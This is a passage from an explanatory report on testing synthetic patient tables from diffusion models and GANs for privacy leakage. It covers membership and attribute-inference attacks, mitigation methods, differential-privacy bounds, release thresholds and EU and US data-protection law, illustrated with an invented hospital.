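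Limiting the attacker to poor reference data protected patients even less. In one test, the researchers shuffled every column of the attacker's diabetes records separately, so the attacker had each column's distribution but no information about how the columns were related. This is roughly what a published summary table provides. In other tests, they replaced up to half of the columns with random values. The black-box version of the loss-based attack weakened only slightly in all of these tests, and the white-box version remained strong. This is probably because the attack only needs examples of how a network's loss differs between records it trained on and records it didn't, and unrealistic records can provide them. The ensemble attack depends more on the reference data. It did worse when the records were heavily corrupted and when the attacker's bank transactions came from a later period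 than the target's.

### Changes that the distance checks missed

The table at the start of this section shows why a hospital shouldn't use DCR to choose between settings. On the bank data, DCR tracked two of the strongest influences on leakage, training time and the number of training records. But it stayed almost flat as networks grew and attacks became more successful. With more diffusion steps, DCR rose and then fell back, although the attacks did not get weaker.

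It fails with larger releases because more rows let an attacker estimate the generator's distribution more precisely but don't change the expected share of rows closer to a training record. That share is the same for 10,000 rows as for 100,000 because the generator draws every row from the same distribution.

Other simple measures did no better. The hitting rate counts real records that have a synthetic row with identical categories and numbers within 3% of the column's range. It indicated high risk in most of the bank experiments, even where the white-box attack found nothing. In the original experiments on the diabetes data, however, the ensemble attack could find members from its distance features alone. That attack trains a classifier on examples of members and non-members, while DCR reduces all the distances to one average.

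### Mixing patients and removing them

TabCutMix, which Fang and colleagues designed for tabular diffusion models, keeps changing patients' records during training so that the generator can't easily memorize them. It makes each new record from two training records with the same outcome, such as those of two readmitted patients. It draws a number $\lambda$ at random between 0 and 1, then takes each column from the first patient with probability $\lambda$ and from the second otherwise. A new record might have Ines's age and sarcoidosis but another patient's HbA1c and referring hospital.

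The mixing also weakens relationships that researchers want to study. Two columns of the new record come from the same patient with probability $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2$, which averages two thirds over all values of $\lambda$. Among patients with the same outcome, a correlation of 0.6 between insulin dose and HbA1c would therefore shrink to about 0.4 in the mixed records. Mixing can also produce impossible patients, such as a pregnant man. TabCutMixPlus reduces both problems by swapping strongly related columns together.

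DynamicCut, from a later paper by Fang and colleagues, instead removes the 10% of records that the synthetic rows match most strongly early in training. It ranks records by their average match strength over the tenth of those early training rounds in which each record's match was strongest. The developer then trains a new generator on the remaining records.

The methods can be combined. The next table shows the results for TabDDPM. Each cell gives the memorization ratio, based on the one-third rule, and then beta-recall, here out of 100.

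| Method | Credit-card defaults | Online shoppers | Census incomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% / 44.4 | 31.4% / 52.6 | 31.0% / 51.5 |
| TabCutMix | 16.8% / 38.7 | 25.6% / 50.1 | 27.6% / 47.4 |
| TabCutMixPlus | 18.0% / 41.9 | 28.5% / 52.3 | 26.1% / 43.5 |
| DynamicCut | 18.7% / 42.6 | 29.4% / 52.7 | 26.8% / 45.5 |
| DynamicCut and TabCutMix | 15.8% / 37.9 | 24.2% / 46.2 | 26.3% / 45.8 |

Every method lowered the ratio by 3% to 23% of its original value. Models trained on the synthetic records predicted outcomes almost as well as before, with scores at most 1.1 points lower. Fang and colleagues write that the combination always gives the lowest ratio, but TabCutMixPlus gave a slightly lower one on the census data.

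Beta-recall fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by as much as eight points. The synthetic tables may have lost some unusual people, who hardly affect an average prediction score. This loss could matter to a hospital with unusual patients, but the datasets here cover customers and incomes, so they can't be used to estimate its size in medical data.

It is also unclear how much privacy the methods add. The ratio may fall partly because the synthetic rows become less realistic. The share of rows closer to a training record than to a held-out one was already between 49% and 52% for TabDDPM before any treatment, so it had almost no room to improve. In another test, Fang and colleagues used TabDDPM to choose which census records to remove, then trained CTGAN, a GAN, on the rest with TabCutMix. CTGAN's ratio fell by 9%, compared with 24% when they used CTGAN to choose the records. Removing records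 chosen with one generator still lowered the ratio for another, which suggests that some records attract matches because of where they lie in the data.

A lower memorization ratio does not prove that membership attacks would do worse. If a hospital has only one patient with acromegaly, for example, TabCutMix pairs his record with many others and, on average, copies his diagnosis into half of the resulting records. None of these closely resembles his record, so a distance rule detects no copy, but the diagnosis can still reveal that he was in the training data. A hospital that tries either method should run the same membership test before and after.

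### What differential privacy promises

None of the measures so far limits what a cleverer attack might find next year. Differential privacy does, because it is a property of the training procedure and not the result of a test. A randomized procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and for any set $S$ of possible outputs,

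$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Let $D$ be a training set with Ines and $D'$ the same set without her. Let $S$ contain every output that would lead a certain attacker to conclude that she was included. The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) for Ines, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR):

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta.$$

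This holds for every attack and every patient, however rare. It also holds however many rows the hospital releases, and even if it publishes the model's weights.

The parameter $\delta$ has to be well below 1 divided by the number of training patients. If a hospital trains on 8,000 patients, a procedure that published the full record of one of them, chosen at random, would satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/8{,}000$. The hospital therefore needs a much smaller $\delta$, such as $10^{-5}$.

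Developers also define a one-record difference between training sets in different ways. For some, it means adding or removing a patient, and for others it means replacing one patient with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 under the first definition can be as much as 2 under the second.

### From epsilon to an attacker's success

With $\varepsilon=1$, an attack with a false-positive rate of 10% can find at most $e\times10\%$, or about 27%, of members. For larger values that formula soon exceeds 100%. A second limit comes from applying the definition to the outputs that don't lead the attacker to flag Ines:

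$$\text{TPR}\le 1-e^{-\varepsilon}(1-\text{FPR}-\delta).$$

At $\varepsilon=8$ this permits an attack that finds 99.97% of members, which is no protection worth the name.

Yet $\varepsilon$ alone can make a generator sound worse than it is, because the two limits allow for the worst procedure with that value. Diffusion models usually get their protection from Gaussian noise. If $\mu$ is the most that one patient can change the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, no attack on a single noisy release can do better than

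$$\text{TPR}=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR})+\mu\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. The table compares the limits at a false-positive rate of 10%, with $\delta=10^{-5}$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Limit for any procedure | $\mu$ for Gaussian noise | Limit for Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 | 16% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.50 | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.93 | 36% |
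| 8 | 99.97% | 1.67 | 65% |

Training adds noise at many steps, and the combined effect on privacy is usually close to that of releasing one result with Gaussian noise. The hospital should ask its developer for the full curve of an attacker's true-positive rate against false-positive rate, because without it the hospital may add more noise than it needs.

The same definition limits other kinds of disclosure. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 40% chance that Ines is in the training data. If $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon=1$, the synthetic table cannot raise that above about 64%, because the odds can grow by a factor of at most $e$. Similarly, if an attacker would have a 0.1% chance of guessing her full record from a table made without her data, including her data can raise that chance to at most about 0.27%.

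For attribute inference, the differential privacy limit is most useful when applied to wrong guesses. Suppose a colleague would guess Ines's depression status correctly 88% of the time from a table made without her record. Including her record can reduce the 12% error rate to no less than 4.4%, so the colleague would be right at most 95.6% of the time. The original 88% comes from general patterns, which differential privacy isn't meant to hide.

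An attack's success rate sets a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. In MIDST, the best black-box attack on single tables found 25% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, which implies an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\ln 2.5$, or about 0.9. The best white-box result, 46%, implies at least 1.5. With 8,000 members and 8,000 non-members, allowing for sampling error would lower the first figure to about 0.8. The MIDST models were trained without differential privacy, so they had no guaranteed $\varepsilon$, and a stronger attack or a more exposed patient would raise these bounds.

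### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

A diffusion model learns by gradient descent. In each step, every record in the batch contributes a gradient, the change to the network's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that record. To make this private, the developer changes the step as follows:

1. Pick a random batch of about $B$ patients and compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
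2. Clip any gradient longer than a set length $C$ down to that length.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every weight's total.
4. Divide by $B$ and update the network.

In symbols, the update uses

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right).$$

Clipping limits the effect of Ines's record on the total to $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Each training step reveals a little more, so the developer adds up the privacy loss across steps and stops training when it reaches the agreed $\varepsilon$.

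The noise lowers utility because it is larger than the gradient it is added to. The default ClavaDDPM network of Shafieinejad and colleagues has roughly 4 million weights. With $C=1$, $\sigma=1$ and batches of 400 patients, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 1/400. Across all the weights, the noise vector has a length of about $\sqrt{4{,}000{,}000}/400=5$, while the average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. Training can still work because the noise changes direction at every step and partly cancels out, but the network will miss fine details.

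By the same calculation, a network with a quarter of the weights receives half as much noise. A hospital with ten times as many patients can use batches ten times as large, which cuts the noise to a tenth at about the same $\varepsilon$. With diffusion models, the developer can also average a patient's gradient over several random noise levels before clipping it, which makes the gradient more accurate without increasing the patient's influence.

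### What the guarantee leaves out

The privacy guarantee covers only the steps the developer has made private. TabDDPM's quantile transformation and a list of categories compiled from the training table use the exact records, before any noise is added. The developer can instead take the categories from a public list of diagnosis codes and set the numerical ranges from medical knowledge. Choosing the best of 20 private training runs by testing each on the real records also reveals some information about those records, as does publishing exact scores.

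A latent diffusion model needs privacy protection in both stages of training. Training the autoencoder privately doesn't by itself protect the encoded records that the diffusion model learns from, because each one still contains information about a patient. Either the diffusion model must be trained privately too, or something else must limit what each encoded record can contribute.

The unit of protection matters just as much. If the table has one row per visit and the developer clips each row's gradient, $\varepsilon=1$ protects a single visit. Ines had three stays in an earlier example. Removing her means removing three rows, each of which adds 1 to the total, so her own $\varepsilon$ is 3. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the general limit on the chance of finding her rises from 27% to about 96%.

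To protect patients, the developer has to add up the gradients from all of a patient's visits and clip the sum. Limiting the number of visits per patient also works, but it shortens the histories of the sickest people, who tend to have the most visits. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite research on classifiers in which related records weakened differential privacy's protection. Relatives in a genetic disease registry might raise a similar problem, since each person's record contains information about the others.

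### Small groups pay the most

Differential privacy limits what researchers can detect by the same inequality that limits attackers. Suppose a pattern appears in the synthetic table only because of $k$ patients, and a researcher tests for it with a 5% false-positive rate. If $\delta$ is negligible, removing those patients changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the researcher's chance of detecting the pattern is at most $5\%\times e^{k\varepsilon}$.

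| Patients behind the pattern | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.5$ | $\varepsilon=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 8% | 14% |
| 2 | 6% | 14% | 37% |
| 5 | 8% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 37% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

These are limits on the best possible procedure. A real generator will do worse, because its privacy budget has to cover everything the network learns, not just one question. Still, the table shows that $\varepsilon=1$ doesn't by itself rule out research on a group of 20, while $\varepsilon=0.1$ nearly rules it out for a group of five. The method is meant to make facts that depend on Ines alone hard to learn.

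Clipping adds to the harm because the network predicts unusual patients badly, which tends to make their gradients long. If a typical patient's gradient has length 0.8 and Ines's has length 4, clipping at 1 leaves the first unchanged and cuts hers to a quarter of its length. The generator then learns about patients like her more slowly, even before any noise is added. A hospital that uses differential privacy should therefore compare its generator's results for small groups with those of an unprotected generator.

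Zhu and colleagues protected a latent diffusion model with differential privacy. They report that, compared with other protected generators, it improved the match with real statistics by 35% on average and usefulness for prediction by 15%, at a similar level of measured privacy risk. Differential privacy had already degraded those other generators, so the gains don't show how close the records came to unprotected ones. Shafieinejad and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that differential privacy can seriously degrade the output of diffusion models. They add that the loss tends to be steep unless the developer can first train on a large public dataset, which few hospitals have for their own patients.

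For this reason, they suggest combining a weak guarantee with the ordinary settings. They cite experiments in which even large values of $\varepsilon$ made attacks less successful. The invented hospital might choose $\varepsilon=8$ with patients as the unit, a modest network and no more training than the records need. Gaussian noise would then limit any attack to finding about 65% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%. If the best attacks the hospital can run find only 12%, the true exposure of an average patient lies between the two figures. More noise would lower the 65% limit, and the hospital can measure the resulting loss of utility by scoring both versions of the synthetic table on held-out patients.

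## Deciding whether a synthetic dataset can be released

Once the invented hospital has tested several generators, it has to choose one and decide who may use the synthetic records. It could combine all the scores into a weighted total, as Yan and colleagues did with ranks, but then good utility could offset a serious privacy leak. Scoring utility and privacy separately avoids this. The systematic review *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data* also treats them as the two main dimensions of an evaluation, and describes this approach as widely used in health care.

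### Choosing between three generators

The hospital plots each candidate dataset's utility for the intended use against its worst privacy result. It discards any candidate that another beats on both measures, then chooses among the rest according to who will use the records and for what.

The result of the most successful attack is more informative than the average. Suppose five attacks do no better than guessing, finding 10% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, while a sixth finds 24%. The average, about 12%, understates the risk because a real attacker could use the sixth attack. Because the highest of several scores is partly luck, the hospital picks the best attack using half of the patients and measures its success on the other half.

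The intended use here is a model that predicts readmission, and the attacker has only the synthetic table and some reference records.

| | Diffusion model, long training | Diffusion model, stopped early | GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission AUROC (0.74 with real records) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Rows closer to a training than a held-out record | 50% | 50% | 49% |
| Median distance to closest training record | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
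| Members found by the best attack | 24% | 12% | 15% |
| Inference risk $R$ for depression | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| AUROC of a shadow-model attack on Ines | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

All three pass the DCR test, yet the best attack finds more than twice as many members of the long-trained model's training set as guessing would. The GAN has the largest median distance, so a hospital that looked only at distances might have picked it as the safest. But it leaks more than the early-stopped model and is less useful for predicting readmission. The hospital checks on several synthetic tables that these differences are larger than the variation between tables, then discards the GAN for that purpose. The GAN would still be a candidate for studying rare diagnoses if it reproduced them better.

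Neither diffusion model is better on both utility and privacy. The long-trained one gains 0.01 in AUROC but is substantially less private. If the attack flagged Ines, an attacker who had put the probability that she is a member at 40% would raise it to 62% for the long-trained model and 44% for the early-stopped one. If guesses about depression are right for 88% of held-out patients, the long-trained model's $R$ of 0.20 means that its table reveals the correct answer for about 190 training patients. For the early-stopped model the figure is about 19, which is within sampling error of zero.

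The early-stopped model is the better choice, but the attack on Ines still succeeds too often for the hospital to release the data openly. The hospital finds that the generator sometimes reproduces her combination of two diagnoses and a small rural hospital. It merges the small hospitals into one category, retrains the generator and repeats every test. Researchers who want to compare small hospitals can't use the new table, so they need another form of access.

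### What medical studies report

Published studies seldom contain enough information for a comparison like this. Kaabachi and colleagues (2025) reviewed five years of research on synthetic medical data. In an interview with SYNTHIA, a European research project on synthetic health data, three of the reviewers said that evaluations should cover general fidelity, usefulness for a particular task, fairness and privacy. Most studies had evaluated only one or two of these four. The reviewers also found that some measures have no clear practical meaning, which makes it nearly impossible to choose between generators.

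Pilgram and colleagues cite this review as evidence that medical researchers don't always test privacy, even when they make synthetic data to protect patients. When they do, they most often use similarity measures, which would not detect the long-trained model's leak.

*Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* sets two privacy targets. No table can fail the first, a minimum DCR of at least zero, because a distance can't be negative. Even an exact copy of the real records meets it. The second, a membership AUROC of about 0.50, is more meaningful, and all the methods in the study met it.

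### What the expert panel agreed on

Pilgram and colleagues tried to establish common rules with a Delphi study, in which experts score statements anonymously over several rounds and receive a summary of the group's answers after each one. They invited 20 data privacy specialists, and 13 took part. After three rounds, the panel agreed on ten of the 11 remaining statements. Many of these deal with baselines and what an attacker knows, but three directly affect the hospital's decision.

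The panel advises against reporting similarity measures alone as evidence of privacy. The hospital can therefore keep DCR as a quick check for faults, but it shouldn't cite a passing result to justify the release.

The panel also wants tests to cover every record, because a group selected in advance as vulnerable may leave out the people most at risk. This concern is sound, but running shadow-model attacks on all 8,000 training patients would take too long. The hospital can run the faster attacks on everyone and use shadow models for only a few dozen patients.

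The third recommendation is that $\varepsilon$ is not an adequate measure of privacy unless it is close to zero, so a hospital should test protected generators like any others. This is convincing for $\varepsilon=8$, where the general limit allows almost any attack to succeed. But it understates the value of $\varepsilon=1$, which meaningfully limits every possible attack, something no set of tests can do.

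The recommendations are expert judgements, and Pilgram and colleagues call for them to be tested in practice. El Emam, the senior researcher, disclosed that he owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic-data business, and one panellist disclosed having led work on synthetic records that a British research service licenses for a fee. The recommendations mostly make it harder for a synthetic table to pass, so there is little sign that these commercial interests influenced them.

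### Where the thresholds come from

Deciding whether to release a synthetic dataset requires a limit on acceptable leakage, but the usual limits are based on precedent rather than evidence about harm to patients.

| Measure | Common limit | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Re-identification risk | 0.09 | Rules for sharing real clinical trial data |
| Corrected membership F1 | 0.2 | Earlier papers |
| Attribute inference | None established | – |
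| $\varepsilon$ | From 0.1 to above 18 | Practice in companies and government |

The 0.2 limit was the only statement that the panel agreed was uncertain, and there is good reason to doubt it. With the invented hospital's real share of members, 40%, an attacker who calls everyone a member has an F1 of 0.571, and a corrected score of 0.2 corresponds to an F1 of 0.657. An attack with perfect precision reaches that F1 only when it finds 49% of members. It could therefore identify 3,900 of the 8,000 training patients without a mistake, and the table would still pass.

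For attribute inference, Pilgram and colleagues proposed limits in the first rounds but dropped them because the supporting evidence came from prediction models in general, not from privacy research. Singapore's official guidance on synthetic data offers limits taken from identity disclosure but acknowledges that they may not apply. The values of $\varepsilon$ in use vary so widely that they hardly amount to a standard. At 0.1, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most about 1.1, while at 18 the maximum is more than 65 million.

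The hospital can instead start from what an attacker would learn. Suppose it decides, before running any tests, that no attack should raise the probability that a patient is a member from 40% to more than 50%. The odds of membership can then grow by at most a factor of 1.5, so an attack with a false-positive rate of 10% may find at most 15% of members. The early-stopped model's 12% is within this limit even allowing for sampling error, and the long-trained model's 24% is far above it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 1.5%. The 50% is still a judgement, but patients and an ethics committee can understand and debate it, which they could hardly do with a corrected F1 of 0.2. If membership alone would reveal a stigmatized disease, the limit should be much stricter.

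### When synthetic records count as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person, but not to anonymous information. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and available technology. Training the generator always falls under the GDPR because the training records are patient data, but it is uncertain whether the synthetic table does.

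The September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* is relevant here, although it did not concern synthetic data. An EU agency had asked shareholders and creditors of a failed bank for comments, replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. The Court of Justice of the EU (2025) explains in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* that such coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. If the recipient can't identify the people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that that regulation's definitions are identical to those in the GDPR.

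The court was stricter about the agency's own duties. The agency had to tell people which organizations would receive their data, even if Deloitte could not identify them, because this duty depends on whether the organization that collected the data can identify them. If the invented hospital sends coded patient records to an outside company to train its generator, the same reasoning suggests that the hospital has to tell its patients.

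In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data would no longer necessarily be personal just because they could be used to identify someone. The European data protection supervisor objected that this would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data." On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their own position, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they want to keep the current definition and clarify when a person is identifiable, and talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position.

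The definition has not changed. On 17 November the German news site netzpolitik.org, on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR amendments as planned, and the European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) doesn't list them among the main votes later that month.

More detailed guidance is also unfinished. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, has published a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and the comment period ended on 30 October 2026. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* describes the draft's approach as specific to the recipient, so the same data may be anonymous for one organization and personal for another.

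Some experts regard most synthetic records as anonymous because no key links a row to a real person. In an April 2026 interview with SYNTHIA, Vallevik, a researcher at the risk-management company DNV, argues that synthetic data can "very often" count as anonymous, depending on how they were made and who holds additional information. Vallevik and a colleague want the assessment to focus on what data an attacker can get, what the attacker would gain and how much effort the attack would take. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, suggests that developers consider using synthetic data "instead of personal data". This wording distinguishes the two, but it is a passing remark about collecting less data from websites and takes no position on records generated from patients' data.

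Other regulators don't accept that synthetic records are automatically anonymous. Pilgram and colleagues quote guidance from Britain, Singapore and South Korea that some risk can remain. Under the South Korean guidance, even fully synthetic data may be anonymous or only pseudonymous, depending on how safe they prove to be. In an extreme case, a generator could copy Ines's record and change only her age, and the result would still be information about her.

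The two sides mostly disagree about whether to presume that synthetic records are anonymous. One side does so unless there is a realistic way to identify someone, while the other wants test results first. Researchers have found leaks in realistic tables, which is a reason to test first. But a successful membership attack doesn't settle whether the records are legally anonymous, because many of these attacks assume that the attacker already has the patient's complete record. The depression test is closer to the legal standard, since a colleague could plausibly know the few facts it requires. By that test, it would be hard to call the long-trained model's table anonymous.

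### European and US rules for health data

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that the EU adopted in 2025, will give researchers another way to use health records. They will apply to a public body in each country for a permit and analyse the data in a secure processing environment, a computer system from which they can't download personal data. They will get anonymized data by default, and coded records if anonymized ones wouldn't serve their purpose. As adopted, most of the rules on research use apply from March 2029. Researchers could train a generator in such an environment, but they could take its output away only if it was not personal data, so the synthetic records would need the same assessment as if the hospital were releasing them.

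In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) provides two routes to de-identification. One is to remove the 18 kinds of identifier that Hallaj and colleagues list. The other is expert determination, in which someone with suitable statistical knowledge concludes and documents that there is a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a person from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. A synthetic table has no names or record numbers to remove, so the first route does little to show what the generator has memorized. The second fits better because an expert can use the results of attacks. HIPAA sets no number for "very small", so the expert has to choose a limit using the same weak precedents as everyone else.

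Neither the GDPR nor HIPAA was written with synthetic data in mind, and Baschet and colleagues see no clear legislation specific to its use in health care. They add that permission to share a synthetic dataset doesn't make it acceptable as evidence. Regulators have no common criteria for evaluating a drug or medical device with synthetic patients, and researchers still have to confirm findings from synthetic data on real data.

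### Open release, contracts and secure environments

| | Open release | Release under contract | Secure environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could attack the table | Anyone | Approved recipients, and anyone who obtains a leaked copy | Approved researchers, with monitoring |
| If a better attack appears | The hospital can't recall the copies | It can demand deletion | It can withdraw access |
| Who can check published results | Anyone | Others who sign the contract | Others who get a permit |
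| Best choice in the example | Early-stopped model with merged hospitals, if it passes the new tests | Early-stopped model with separate hospitals | Real records, with synthetic ones for preparation |

If the hospital releases the dataset openly, it has to consider everyone who might have information about a patient, including the former nurse who would recognize Ines. It also has to leave a margin for attacks that nobody has invented yet. Later releases add to the risk, because an attacker can combine several tables generated from the same patients' records.

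A contract can forbid attempts to identify patients, limit who sees the table and require its deletion. These terms make an attack less likely, but they don't make the data less vulnerable to one. Whether a contract can also help make data legally anonymous is disputed. In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) commented on plans to make Google share search data with competitors. Rijo (2026) reports in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* that the board accepted anonymization backed by contracts, although it called the click data highly unique. The board's chair, Talus (2026), warned in the letter that the measures might not be sufficient in other circumstances, so a hospital shouldn't rely on this case to treat a table that leaks patient information as anonymous.

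A secure environment protects patients the most, but it also weakens the case for synthetic data. If approved researchers work there under supervision, the hospital can often give them the real records, which produce better answers and valid confidence intervals. The synthetic table is still useful for writing and testing code while they wait for a permit. That task doesn't require the extra accuracy of the long-trained model, so there is almost no reason to keep that model, even though it is the most useful of the three candidates. It might be worth keeping if the hospital's rules bar outside researchers from the real records even under supervision.

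### What a report should state

Nobani (2026) examined 17 surveys of research on synthetic data, most of them about health care, and found that reports often leave out the measures, data splits, baselines or code that readers would need. Baschet and colleagues want fidelity, utility and privacy tests to be the minimum for any study in their field, cardiology. For a reader to judge whether a synthetic patient table is both useful and safe to release, a report should state:

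- what the table is for, who will receive it, and whether they also get the trained generator;
- how many patients and records the generator learned from, how the developer split them, and whether all of a patient's records stayed in the same group;
- the generator's settings and training time, the number of synthetic rows, and whether the tested model is the one behind the release;
- utility for the intended task compared with real records, including results for small groups of patients;
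- what each attack assumes the attacker knows, and whether the same attack succeeds against a deliberately overtrained generator;
- the results of every attack, not just the most reassuring, with separate figures for training and held-out patients, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, and the variation between tables;
- which individual patients the hospital tested, how it chose them, and the worst result;
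- for differential privacy, the values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and whether they protect a patient or a single visit;
- the limits for acceptable leakage, the reasons for them, and whether the hospital set them before it saw the results;
- who ran the tests, and whether they profit from the release.
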